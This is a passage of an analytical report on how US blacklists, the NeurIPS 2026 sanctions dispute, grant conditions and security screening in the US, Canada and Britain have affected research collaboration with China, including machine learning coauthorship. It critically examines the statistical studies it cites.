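The dates of the listings also fit the decline badly. Lu and Xiao place the listing of two Harbin universities in May 2019, just before the decline, but the Commerce Department listed them in June 2020 and added three more of the seven that December. The other two, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University, had been on the list since 2001, and the group's papers with Americans grew for more than a decade after that. The decline therefore began too early for the 2020 listings to have started it, especially given journals' publication lag.

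The listings could still have deepened the decline later, but so could the visa proclamation of May 2020, since people with ties to these seven universities are likely candidates for visa refusal. Both measures targeted the same institutions within months of each other, so a study of these universities alone can't separate their effects.

Some of the study's numbers are also hard to believe. It reports that the seven universities led 203,112 collaborations with Americans, which would be about four fifths of all the multi-author papers they led. The count probably includes many papers with no American author. The study also dates the first joint paper with an American institution to 2007. Web of Science began linking authors to their addresses at about that time, so the date more likely reflects a change in the database than the start of collaboration. The reported fall after 2019 may be real,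 but these figures aren't reliable enough to measure its size.

For machine learning, the study's most serious limitation is that it covers only journals, so it would not detect a decline in NeurIPS conference papers written jointly by researchers in Harbin and Illinois.

Listing had one clear direct effect on universities. In June 2020, the American company MathWorks cut the two Harbin universities off from MATLAB, a programming environment that engineers use heavily. Machine learning researchers were less exposed to such cutoffs because they mostly use free, published software such as PyTorch, which export controls do not cover.

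### The missing comparison

No later study appears to have compared listed universities with similar unlisted ones. Such a study would repeat Lu and Xiao's contrast between American and other partners at both groups of universities. Let $\Delta U$ be the change in papers with Americans and $\Delta E$ the change in papers with Europeans, with $L$ for listed universities and $N$ for unlisted ones:

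$$\text{effect of listing} = (\Delta U_L - \Delta E_L) - (\Delta U_N - \Delta E_N)$$

Suppose that listed universities lose 200 papers with Americans and gain 100 with Europeans, so the change in American papers minus the change in European papers is −300. Similar unlisted universities lose 100 and gain 80, for a difference of −180. Generally worsening relations between the two countries then account for 180 of the 300 papers, and listing for the other 120. Lu and Xiao's design would attribute all 300 to the sanctions. If some collaborations with Americans moved from listed to unlisted universities, the estimate of 120 would still be too high.

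The Pentagon made the effects of blacklisting easier to study when it added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which both publish a lot of machine learning research, to its section 1286 list but left Tsinghua off. In August 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'* (2026), the department also gave 30 leading American research universities two weeks to review their ties with institutions on the list. An analyst could compare Shanghai Jiao Tong with Tsinghua, and the 30 universities with similar American ones that were not asked to do so. Machine learning papers appear quickly enough that the analyst could get first results from the 2027 conferences.

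### Joint patents after listing

The best evidence on the Entity List is about companies. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, matches the list to a worldwide patent database. Its sample contains about 28,000 Chinese firms that filed patents in at least three years between 2006 and 2021. Of these, 182 were on the list or belonged to a group that was. The sample excludes universities and research institutes but includes companies affiliated with them.

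Blacklisted firms filed far more patents than other firms even before they were listed, so Cao and colleagues matched each one to an unlisted firm in the same sector with a similar patent record, then applied difference-in-differences. The main estimates cover firms that the Commerce Department added to the blacklist between 2013 and 2019, including Huawei and several AI companies.

Cao and colleagues found that after being listed, firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than matched firms, or 14.0 percent fewer when adjusted for citations. The two groups had followed similar trends before the listings. A second method, designed for cases where firms join the list in different years, gave a fall of about 24 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

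Co-patenting also declined. The number of US-based inventors per patent fell by 0.115, and the number based in Europe, Canada or Australia fell by 0.041. Among blacklisted firms as a whole, the estimated gain in inventors from advanced Asian economies was 0.012, with a standard error of 0.052, so the true change could easily be zero. This estimate gives little support to Cao and colleagues' conclusion that Chinese firms are turning towards Asia.

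The declines are hard to convert into percentages. In the sample used to study collaboration before sanctions, firms averaged 0.11 US inventors per patent and 0.009 from the European group. The estimated declines are larger than both averages, which suggests that blacklisted firms started with many more foreign inventors than typical firms did.

Some of the apparent loss of American inventors may come from missing addresses. For about 47 percent of the inventors in the database, Cao and colleagues had to infer the country from the patent office where the inventor first filed. When the Chinese record of a patent lacked an address, they could sometimes find it in a foreign filing. But blacklisted firms cut their foreign filings by about 16 percent, so an American on a Huawei team might appear in the data as American before the listing and as Chinese after it, even if they never left the team.

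Even if a blacklisted company really lost American inventors, it may not have ended a partnership with another organisation. In July 2019, two months after the Commerce Department blacklisted Huawei, the company's American research subsidiary Futurewei laid off about 600 of its 850 employees. In patent data, their departure would appear as a fall in US-China collaboration, although the layoffs took place within one corporate group.

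American inventors were becoming less important to Chinese patenting before most of the listings. From 2002 to 2012 they contributed to about a third of the patents granted to Chinese applicants through the American, European and international systems. Since 2012, Chinese applicants have relied relatively more on inventors in Europe and advanced East Asia. The number of Chinese firms on the Entity List didn't jump until 2018.

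The comparison with unlisted firms removes this earlier trend only if the trend was the same in both groups. Cao and colleagues matched firms on their patents, not on their earlier collaborations. If the firms that the US government later blacklisted were already losing American co-inventors faster than their matches, the estimate of 0.115 is too large.

### Who lost most, and who else was affected

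Cao and colleagues also separated firms that had worked with American inventors before the listing from those that hadn't. They ran similar comparisons for unlisted Chinese firms and American firms in the same technology fields, mostly telecommunications and measurement. The table combines their coefficients and converts the patent coefficients into approximate percentages.

| Firms | Patents filed | US inventors per patent |
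|---|---|---|
| Blacklisted Chinese firms | −10% | −0.12 |
| With earlier US co-inventors | −19% | −0.19 |
| Without | +56% | +0.26 |
| Unlisted Chinese firms in the same fields | −7% | −0.03 (not significant) |
| With earlier US co-inventors | −9% | −0.11 |
| Without | +4% (not significant) | +0.36 |
| US firms in the same fields | 0% | Not estimated |
| With earlier Chinese co-inventors | −6% | Not estimated |
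| Without | +23% | Not estimated |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the loss of American partners explains the whole fall in patents. That is plausible, since a firm that relied on American expertise had more to lose. But the table contains some odd results. For example, it is hard to see why blacklisting one firm would add 0.36 American inventors per patent, more than three times the average, at unlisted Chinese firms in the same field that had no earlier American partners.

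The method probably produces part of this pattern. For blacklisted firms, the regression is

$$y_{it} = \beta(\text{Listed}_i \times \text{Post}_{it}) + \alpha(\text{Listed}_i \times \text{Post}_{it} \times \text{US}_i) + \psi_i + \delta_{jt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $\text{US}_i$ equals 1 for a firm with earlier American co-inventors, $\psi_i$ captures constant differences between firms, and $\delta_{jt}$ captures changes that affect a whole sector $j$ in year $t$. The patent version also controls for earlier patenting. Neither version has a separate term for what happened over time to *unlisted* firms with American partners. If they were losing those partners too, as the drift since 2012 suggests, $\alpha$ attributes some of this general decline to the sanctions.

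Firms that start without American partners can only gain them, like the comparison group in the study of American life scientists. The overall estimates are therefore more reliable than those that divide firms by their earlier partners.

Unlisted Chinese firms in affected fields filed about 7 percent fewer patents, but their overall loss of American co-inventors was too small to distinguish from zero. The patent result doesn't establish that American inventors became wary of unlisted Chinese firms as well. Those firms might have filed fewer patents for other reasons, such as losing an important customer or supplier. Cao and colleagues did find fewer patents in fields that drew heavily on the sanctioned fields, and more in fields that the sanctioned fields drew on.

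### Why other studies find more innovation

Several studies find that blacklisting increased innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies traded on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, finds that those on the Entity List raised their research spending and patent applications. *Export controls and innovation performance* (2024) reports more innovation at blacklisted firms and spillovers across their industries. You, Yu and Lü, in *失之东隅，收之桑榆*, find that blacklisting also improved the quality of companies' patents, whereas Cao and colleagues estimate a larger fall in innovation after adjusting for quality.

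The studies may conflict partly because their samples differ. Studies of listed companies leave out Huawei, which is privately owned. They may also include more firms with few American ties and good access to state support. If Cao and colleagues' results for firms without American co-inventors are roughly right, a sample of listed companies could show a rise in patents while a broader sample shows a fall.

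Companies can also spend more on research and get less from it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* that research intensity rose by 16.58 percent in the year after blacklisting, while innovation output barely changed or fell. They attribute the extra investment partly to government subsidies. A company that loses its supply of American components may have to pay engineers to redesign products around Chinese ones, and much of that work recreates something the company could previously buy.

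The rise in intensity could also come from lower sales, because intensity usually means research spending divided by sales. If sales fall by 14 percent and spending stays the same, intensity rises by about 16 percent. Even the effect on spending is disputed, since *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research investment or intensity among blacklisted firms compared with matched firms between 2015 and 2022.

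The results may also depend on how long a study follows the companies. Liu and Li (2023), in *美国对华出口管制与中国企业创新*, used data on manufacturers from 2013 to 2021 and found that export controls reduced innovation output at first, but the effect faded. Innovation spending rose immediately and stayed higher. They attribute the initial loss to blocked flows of knowledge and the extra spending to a stronger incentive to innovate. A study with many recently blacklisted firms would therefore give more weight to the initial loss, while one that followed firms for longer could find a recovery.

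Patent counts also depend on factors other than invention. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) lists commercial strategy, export plans and government incentives among them. A blacklisted company may file more patents in China because officials reward signs of self-reliance, and fewer in the United States because it has lost its customers there. Cao and colleagues reduce this problem by counting each invention once, however many countries the company filed it in, but official rewards could still affect the total.

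*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that applications from the United States to the Chinese patent office fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted technology fields, relative to unrestricted ones. This is a substantial change in where American applicants sought patent protection, but it doesn't show that they collaborated less with Chinese inventors, because a company that stopped filing in China may never have had a Chinese co-inventor.

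The findings on spending and total patents are consistent with a fall in joint work with Americans, because a company can lose its American co-inventors, hire more engineers in Shenzhen and end up with more patents than before. *战略主动视角下产学研合作创新的驱动因素研究* (Ni, Peng and Zhong, 2025) gives direct evidence of a shift towards domestic partners. In its 2013 to 2022 data on companies listed on the mainland exchanges, joint patenting with Chinese universities or research institutes rose after Entity List events.

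Ni, Peng and Zhong attribute the increase to companies' greater awareness of supply risks and to more government support. It was larger among state-owned and high-technology companies. Companies gained domestic partners after the sanctions, which is displacement at the company level. But the study doesn't show that the new partners in Harbin or Beijing did the work that Americans used to do.

### What companies can tell us about universities

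The effects found in studies of companies are probably larger than the Entity List's effects on universities. The fundamental research exclusion covers most academic machine learning but not a company's confidential designs. A listed company also loses suppliers of components and customers, so it could file fewer patents even if its researchers kept all their collaborators.

Any effect on ordinary academic coauthorship must therefore come mainly from caution or from other measures that use the same lists. The patent data can't be used to measure that caution because they exclude Chinese universities by design.

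The evidence is more directly relevant to machine learning papers with company authors. Huawei and SenseTime both publish at the main conferences, and their researchers often work with universities. A company that closes its American laboratory will probably lose some joint papers along with its joint patents. The number of lost papers is unknown, because Cao and colleagues didn't link inventors to their publications.

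Existing American ties seem to matter. Aghion and colleagues found that joint papers fell more among Chinese researchers who relied more on Americans, and Cao and colleagues found that patents fell more among firms with American co-inventors. The result for researchers is better supported, but the result for firms still gives some reason to expect that averaging over all of a listed university's staff will miss losses among the few with close American partners.

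### The NeurIPS 2026 dispute

A blacklist came closest to directly restricting machine learning papers in March 2026. On March 23, the California non-profit foundation that runs NeurIPS published that year's conference handbook. According to the handbook, as reported in *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the conference could not provide services including "peer review, editing, and publishing" to organisations under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that also covered the Entity List.

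The restriction would have gone well beyond what the Entity List requires. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the handbook indicated a ban on the listed organisations and their collaborators. An American student with one coauthor at Huawei could have been unable to present their joint paper at NeurIPS, although writing it was lawful. Baptista described the rule in Reuters as an expansion of earlier restrictions on submissions.

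Chinese professional bodies responded within days. On March 25, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide academic services to the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, condemned the organisers for politicising academic affairs, according to Tang (2026) in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. CAST also said it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend the conference, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

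The organisers reversed course on March 27. In a statement on its website, NeurIPS (2026) explained that the handbook had linked to a sanctions tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The organisers apologised and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team. They replaced the link, clarified the policy and wrote that NeurIPS "welcomes submissions from all compliant institutions and individuals". They described the corrected policy as consistent with those of the IEEE and ACM, another large computing society, and with NeurIPS's practice in earlier years.

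The organisers withdrew the broad restriction but did not promise to ignore sanctions. The Wire China reports that they had meant to apply only a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* attributes the confusion to unclear communication about how far the policy would limit publishing, editing and reviewing by people at sanctioned institutions.

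The broad rule lasted four days and ended before the May submission deadline, so it can't have led NeurIPS to reject any papers. Its effects came through the Chinese response, which outlasted it. CAST maintained that it would not count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior role in reviewing, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers.

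An American could still list a joint NeurIPS paper as a major achievement, while a Chinese coauthor might get no credit for it from CAST. They would have to agree on another conference, accept the unequal credit or write separate papers. One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was unsure whether to submit, in part because his collaborators at different institutions and companies had different priorities.

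The boycott wasn't complete, since the conference's organising committee included people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Some of the reaction also came from researchers at American universities. Caixin Global reports that Nan Jiang, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, declined to review for the conference for the first time since 2020.

An organisation had again applied restrictions that American law didn't require, as the IEEE did when it briefly banned Huawei reviewers in 2019. A Chinese boycott could do much more damage in 2026 than in 2019. Chinese researchers had presented more papers than Americans at the previous NeurIPS, and Tsinghua had overtaken Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis that The Wire China cites. CAST also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how the conferences could become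 more competitive.

The papers accepted for NeurIPS 2026 will show whether US-China collaborations fell there, but a fall could just mean that authors submitted elsewhere. ICLR 2027 provides a check because its submission deadline came after the dispute. If joint US-China papers fall at NeurIPS and rise by a similar amount at ICLR, the boycott mostly moved papers from one conference to the other. If they fall at both, and papers by Chinese and European coauthors do not, the dispute probably damaged US-China partnerships.

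## Effects of grant conditions and security screening

American scientists who had worked with Chinese coauthors received less federal research money after 2018 than similar scientists whose foreign partners were in other countries. It is unclear whether agencies turned them down or the scientists stopped applying. According to the Canadian government's published screening figures, officials there have refused very few applications on security grounds. If Canada's screening reduced collaboration, it probably did so mainly before anyone submitted an application.

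### Federal money for scientists with Chinese partners

The main evidence comes from *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that studied AI conferences. The study used Dimensions, a database that links publications to 7.1 million grants, to identify 13,104 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese coauthors between 2009 and 2013. These scientists had also published at least three papers between 2014 and 2018 and led or co-led at least one grant. Another 52,059 scientists met similar criteria, but their foreign coauthors all came from countries other than China.

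Li and colleagues then matched the two groups on field, career stage, earlier funding, output, citations and several other characteristics. The matched sample has 6,926 scientists with Chinese coauthors and 13,685 without. To calculate annual funding, they divided each grant equally among its leaders and spread each share evenly over the grant's life. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed between 2014–2018 and 2019–2023.

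The scientists with Chinese coauthors received an estimated 17.5 percent less federal money a year than the comparison group. They received an estimated 17.1 percent less from all American sources and 10.8 percent less from all sources combined, though the last estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.059).

The 17.5 percent figure probably overstates the dollars lost because of how logarithms handle zero funding. The regression includes all 20,611 scientists in all ten years, and many of them must have had years without a federal grant. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add one dollar to every amount first. On that scale, losing a whole grant counts for far more than having one reduced.

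Suppose 710 of 1,000 scientists receive $150,000 a year and the other 290 receive nothing, which gives an average close to the one in the study. If 16 of the 710 lose everything, the group's dollars fall by 2.3 percent. But the average logarithm falls by

$$\frac{16 \times \ln(150{,}001)}{1{,}000} \approx 0.19$$

which converts to a loss of about 17 percent. If the same analyst measured funding in thousands of dollars, the estimate would be about 8 percent. The study's result for the number of federal grants also suggests a smaller loss, probably of 2 or 3 percent. That scientists with Chinese coauthors lost funding is therefore much better established than how much they lost.

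The study doesn't test any particular grant condition. It treats the worsening of US-China relations after 2018 as a single event, so its estimate combines the effects of disclosure rules, investigations and prosecutions. It also doesn't give a separate estimate for machine learning.

### Scientists who stopped publishing

Li and colleagues counted a scientist as having left research after three consecutive years without a publication. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of those with Chinese coauthors were still active, compared with 95 percent of the comparison group. The difference amounts to about 200 people. The groups had left at similar rates before 2019, but this is weak evidence that they were comparable, because the sample included only scientists who had published at least three papers between 2014 and 2018.

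Scientists of Asian descent, whom the study identified from their names, made up 56 percent of the group with Chinese coauthors and 64 percent of its members who stopped publishing. If 8 percent of the whole group stopped publishing, the rate was about 9 percent among scientists of Asian descent and 6.5 percent among the rest. In the comparison group, scientists of Asian descent made up similar shares of the whole group and of those who stopped publishing.

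Some of these people may have taken jobs in industry, a common move in machine learning that often means publishing less. Others may have retired early or moved abroad to posts where they no longer published. The study can't distinguish between these outcomes, and only some of them would be a loss to research.

The departures may also explain much of the fall in funding. If the extra 3 percent who stopped publishing lost all their federal money, the group's average on the logarithmic scale would fall by about 0.26. The study's estimated fall is 0.265, or 0.193 after controlling for the number of papers each scientist published and other characteristics. Some who left will have kept a grant for a while, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, the average could have fallen this far even if most scientists who stayed in research lost little.

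### Changing topics

A professor who expects trouble over one line of work can move to another. To measure this, Li and colleagues compared the journals that each paper cites with the journals that the same scientist's papers had cited in the previous five-year period. For the $N$ papers a scientist published in a year, the measure, which they call pivot size, is

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p} \left(1 - \cos(V_p, V_{\text{base}})\right)$$

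where $V_p$ lists how often paper $p$ cites each journal and $V_{\text{base}}$ lists the same for the earlier papers. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites entirely different journals scores 1. If a scientist used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites A and C equally, the score is 0.5.

Scientists with Chinese coauthors and those in the comparison group both changed topics more after 2018. The average measure of topic change rose from 0.507 to 0.527 in the first group and from 0.505 to 0.518 in the second. After controls, the estimated effect is 0.010, which is statistically significant but small. The average doesn't distinguish between many people changing topics slightly and a few changing them a lot. The scientists with Chinese coauthors also changed topics more in papers that appeared before their first new grant of the period,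 so they weren't just following the terms of new awards.

Part of the increase might come from losing coauthors rather than changing topics. A coauthor in Shanghai brings his own reading to a paper, so dropping him could change which journals it cites even if the subject stays the same. The measure could also miss real changes of topic in machine learning, where researchers on many topics cite the same few venues. If the hypothetical professor moved from image models to language models, she would still mostly cite NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

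Scientists who changed topics more lost less federal money. On the study's logarithmic scale, the estimated effect on funding is

$$-0.525 + 0.685 \times \phi$$

so it shrinks as $\phi$ rises and reaches zero at about 0.77, well above the average. When the study simply split the scientists by how far they had moved, those who had changed topics received about as much federal money as their counterparts in the comparison group. Those who had stayed with their old topics received less.

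Changing topics would have offset little of the loss for the group as a whole. Multiplying the extra change of 0.010 by 0.685 gives about 0.007, less than 4 percent of the estimated loss of 0.193. The new topics also may not have brought in the money, since scientists with secure funding are freer to try something new.

The benefit appeared only in what the study calls low-risk fields. In high-risk fields, such as particle physics, nanotechnology and digital hardware, scientists who changed topics more also lost more funding. Li and colleagues suggest that political tensions leave researchers in these fields less room to adapt. This could happen because a sensor specialist, for example, can most easily move to another kind of sensor, which a cautious funder may find just as worrying. A bigger move would lead to a field where reviewers don't know the specialist's work.

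The study classified fields as high-risk if an above-median share of their scientists had stopped publishing, rather than using a government list of sensitive technologies. A field that people were leaving for other reasons, such as better pay in industry, could therefore count as high-risk. In such a field, changing topic or losing grants might be a sign of a career already in difficulty. Departures were concentrated in a few areas, including engineering and computing, but that category is too broad to show whether machine learning would count as high-risk.

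Changing topics also did not clearly protect scientists of Asian descent or early-career scientists. Scientists of Asian descent changed topics to a similar extent whether or not they had Chinese coauthors. Li and colleagues suspect that even those who had never worked with anyone in China felt pressure to change topics. If so, the rules affected part of the comparison group too, and the overall estimate for topic change is too low.

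### Turned down, or never applied?

Grant databases record awards but not applications, so they can't show whether a drop in awards came from fewer applications or a lower success rate. If 1,000 scientists each submit one proposal and a quarter succeed, an agency makes 250 awards. The total falls to 225 if 100 of them stop applying and the success rate stays the same, or if everyone applies and the success rate drops to 22.5 percent. An agency could respond to fewer applications with clearer rules and reassurance, while a lower success rate would call for changes in how it reviews proposals.

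Other evidence also suggests that scientists stopped applying. The survey by Xie and colleagues linked fear to thoughts of avoiding federal grants. Li and colleagues found that senior scientists lost more money, and note that an earlier survey had found senior scientists less likely to apply. But senior scientists usually have more grants to lose, so their larger losses fit either explanation.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may also have marked some applicants down because of their Chinese ties. In *Research Security* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, says funding agencies should assess their safeguards against discrimination. That is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't show how many awards applicants lost because of it.

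Investigations could have removed some funding directly. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours stricter grant conditions, released more than 700 pages of records from NSF's inspector general with its report *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The records describe undisclosed Chinese positions and pay, along with recommendations to suspend researchers or bar them from federal funding. The committee argues that some of these cases were more than paperwork errors. Even if it is right, selected cases don't show how common such conduct was among the thousands of scientists with Chinese coauthors.

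NSF and the other agencies could settle much of this with their own records of who applied before and after 2018 and how reviewers scored each proposal. A fall in applications would indicate caution among researchers, while lower scores for proposals of similar quality would indicate bias among reviewers.

### The Pentagon's audits

The Pentagon has recently pressured universities rather than individual applicants. In August 2026, it told 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions and threatened to withdraw funding from any that did not end problematic arrangements. Hollingsworth (2026) reports in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* that an unnamed official told the Associated Press the 30 included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins.

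In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 audited universities had dealt with their ties to institutions on the section 1286 list. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions", an average of fewer than three per university if the total was not much above 80. The House committee's chairman welcomed the result, which Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026) describes as the end of more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities of concern, though the Pentagon's wording is looser. An action might end a busy joint laboratory or an exchange agreement unused for years, and neither description gives the number of researchers or papers involved.

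The total may be low because universities had already withdrawn from many of these partnerships. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told Hollingsworth that most of the council's members had moved away from working with listed institutions in the years after the first list came out. If so, the list was already reducing collaboration well before the Pentagon banned funding for fundamental research with those institutions, and a study that starts with the ban would miss much of the effect.

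Some of the terminations were precautionary and involved organisations not on the list. The Pentagon publicly praised seven universities, and an assistant secretary commended them for not "settling for minimum compliance". An unlisted Chinese university may therefore be a poor comparison for a listed one, because Americans may be ending collaborations with both.

### Canada's screening figures

Canada began screening grant applications three years before its 2024 policy on sensitive technology. Its National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships, published in July 2021, at first covered only projects with a private-sector partner in one programme of the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC). Applicants fill in a form about the risks of the research and the partner. According to the Government of Canada's *Risk Assessment Review Process*, the agency checks the form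 against public sources and sends possible risks to an internal committee, which decides whether to consult the national security departments.

The table combines pilot figures from the Government of Canada's *Progress report 2021-2023* with later figures from its *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies*. The later period also includes a biomedical programme.

| | July 2021–July 2022 | April 2023–March 2024 |
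|---|---|---|
| Applications covered | 1,158 | 1,140 |
| Referred for security review | 48 (4.1%) | 24 (2.1%) |
| Refused on security grounds | 32 | 4 |
| Refused, as share of those referred | 67% | 17% |
| Refused, as share of all applications | 2.8% | 0.4% |

During the pilot, officials referred about 4 percent of applications and refused two thirds of those, but these figures are out of date. In 2023–24, officials refused four applications on security grounds, while 364 failed on scientific merit.

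Refusals may have fallen because applicants learned to manage the risks. The share who identified their project's risks accurately rose from 47 to 65 percent. Researchers with risky partners may also have stopped applying, in which case the low refusal rate would be a sign that the policy was changing behaviour. Total applications rose from about 83 a month up to March 2023 to about 95 a month in the following year, which doesn't suggest a mass withdrawal. But the extra programme inflates the later figure, and losing a few dozen projects with Chinese partners would hardly change the total.

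Interviews suggest that at least some researchers did withdraw. Science|Business' *The security crackdown by Canadian government is hampering research collaboration with China* (2023) reports that some scientists had stopped submitting applications and others had quietly dropped collaborators in China. Qiao Sun, who headed a mechanical engineering department at the University of Calgary, had decided not to apply for grants. She said colleagues were finishing their existing contracts and did not intend to renew them. Another professor ignored his research office's advice to leave out a partner in Hong Kong and won the grant. The agencies did not tell refused applicants why, which made it hard for other researchers to learn which collaborations were acceptable.

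The list of sensitive research areas was little help. Dr. Özsu, a Canadian researcher, complained in University Affairs' *Researchers decry a lack of clarity under national security risk assessments* that he could not think of a field of science or engineering it left out. With a list that broad, a machine learning researcher cannot tell a sensitive project from a harmless one, so the safest choice is to avoid the partner altogether.

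Universities also do a lot of screening themselves. According to its *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report*, the University of Calgary's security staff wrote reports on 852 organisations that year and briefed researchers or other staff on about a third of them. The federal agencies had referred only 24 applications from the whole country the year before. The national figures leave out any partnership that ended after a conversation with the university's security office.

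Security review also delays applications. NSERC met its usual deadline for 74 percent of the applications that did not need a review and for only 14 percent of those that did. The agency plans to allow ten more weeks for referred applications. In machine learning, where a method can become outdated within a year, some applicants may choose a different partner just to avoid the wait.

The government found that the guidelines had no discernible effect on the diversity of funded applicants, citing a rise from 59 to 70 percent in the success rate of applicants who identified as a visible minority. This is some evidence against growing bias in the decisions, but it doesn't show whether some people stopped applying, and both figures come from after the guidelines took effect.

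The official reports don't break down refusals by technology, so the number that involved AI is unknown. They describe the projects refused in 2023–24 only as combining sensitive research with a company that had public ties to foreign states known to target universities and businesses. They also contain no estimate of the effect on coauthorship. Because the guidelines cover projects with companies, even a complete record of refusals would provide little evidence about collaborations such as a Toronto professor writing papers with a colleague at a Chinese university.

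The 2024 policy is much closer to that case, because it applies to researchers' ties with listed universities and institutes. The government deferred the policy's first results to the annual report for 2024–25. An analyst could measure the effect on machine learning by comparing Canadian papers coauthored with researchers at listed Chinese universities to those coauthored with researchers at unlisted ones, before and after May 2024. Australian or European papers coauthored with researchers at the same universities could provide a further comparison. The first grants under the policy would have led to few papers before 2025, so a useful study needs data from at least 2026 and 2027.

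### Britain: too cautious or not cautious enough?

The University of Manchester's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* sets out a seven-month project to study how academics respond to security measures. The project would use publication records to find academics with foreign partners, survey many of them and interview some in depth. This sampling method improves on the volunteer survey by Xie and colleagues, though people who are upset about security rules may still be more likely to reply.

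The resulting report, published in September 2026, found that academics were critical of the tighter measures and concluded that these can discourage collaboration, according to Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026). The project had no comparison group or earlier survey of the same people, so it can't show how many joint papers Britain lost.

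In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that British research security "lacks agility and speed" and that cautious universities therefore give up "potentially valuable" collaborations, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026). In its report, *China and the UK economy* (2026), the committee calls for more resources for research security to keep sensitive technology from reaching China. A university that can get a quick answer about a machine learning project has less reason to reject the project as a precaution.

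The UK government's advice service is small for its task. *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026) reports 13 advisers and contact with more than 155 institutions, or about 12 per adviser. The team handled over 500 cases between March 2022 and March 2026, and artificial intelligence was among the topics it advised on most. These figures show demand for advice, but not whether the projects went ahead.

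Others complain that academics take too little notice of the danger. *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*, a commentary reposted by Wired-Gov, argues that official warnings go unheeded because they lack vivid examples. Both complaints can be right, since a compliance office may block a harmless project while a professor elsewhere in the same university accepts money without asking where it came from. An average effect on collaboration would not show this, because a modest fall could consist mostly of lost harmless work.

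### The Wolf Amendment remains unmeasured

The Wolf Amendment has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011, but no published study appears to have measured its effect on coauthorship. Advocates and critics of newer bans therefore have no estimate to cite of how many collaborations the amendment prevented.

This is a missed opportunity, because the amendment is easier to study than most later rules. It took effect seven years before the China Initiative and nine years before the pandemic, which leaves a long period unaffected by either. Researchers could compare American astronomers who relied on NASA grants with those who relied on NSF grants, counting each group's papers with Chinese coauthors before and after 2011. The effect might be small, because some astronomers have money from both agencies and NASA's direct cooperation with China was already limited.

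One episode suggests that the amendment restricted more in practice than its text required. In 2013 a NASA centre barred Chinese scientists from a conference on the Kepler space telescope. It reversed the decision after astronomers threatened a boycott and Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the amendment, objected that the law did not require the exclusion.

Even a good estimate would be hard to apply to machine learning, because researchers in that field can often do without any particular funder. An astronomer, by contrast, may depend on a space telescope that only NASA can provide.

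### What a refused applicant can still do

When a funder rejects a proposal because of a risky partner, it immediately stops taxpayers from supporting the work. If the funder also wants to stop the work itself or keep the results from the partner, success depends on whether the applicant can pay for the project another way.

In the American data, Li and colleagues estimated a smaller loss for total funding than for federal funding, which gives some support to the idea that scientists find other money. They did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Dimensions has limited coverage of grants from universities and companies, so scientists may have replaced more of the money than the data show.

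Some machine learning projects are easier to carry out without a grant than others. The invented professor could test a cheaper training method on her university's own cluster, with a student whom the department pays as a teaching assistant, but she could not train a very large model that way. A refusal is therefore most likely to stop projects that need a lot of computing power or several years of salaries, whether or not they are the most dangerous.

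Replacement money may also come with less scrutiny. In September 2026 the British government told universities to end all arrangements with the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5, the domestic security service, said Chinese intelligence had secretly funded projects through the institute, including some on artificial intelligence, and that more than 100 academics with British links had worked on them (Associated Press, *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute*, 2026). There is no indication that these academics had first been refused public grants, but the case shows that other money was available for such work and that a check on applications to a public funder would not have caught that funding.

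The Canadian guidelines have the same gap, since every project they cover already has a private partner. If NSERC refuses to contribute, a large company may be able to pay the university directly or do the work in its own laboratory. The University of Waterloo ruled out direct payments from Huawei in May 2023, when it announced that it would end its contracts with the company by the end of the year.

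## Whether sensitive topics lost more collaboration than harmless ones

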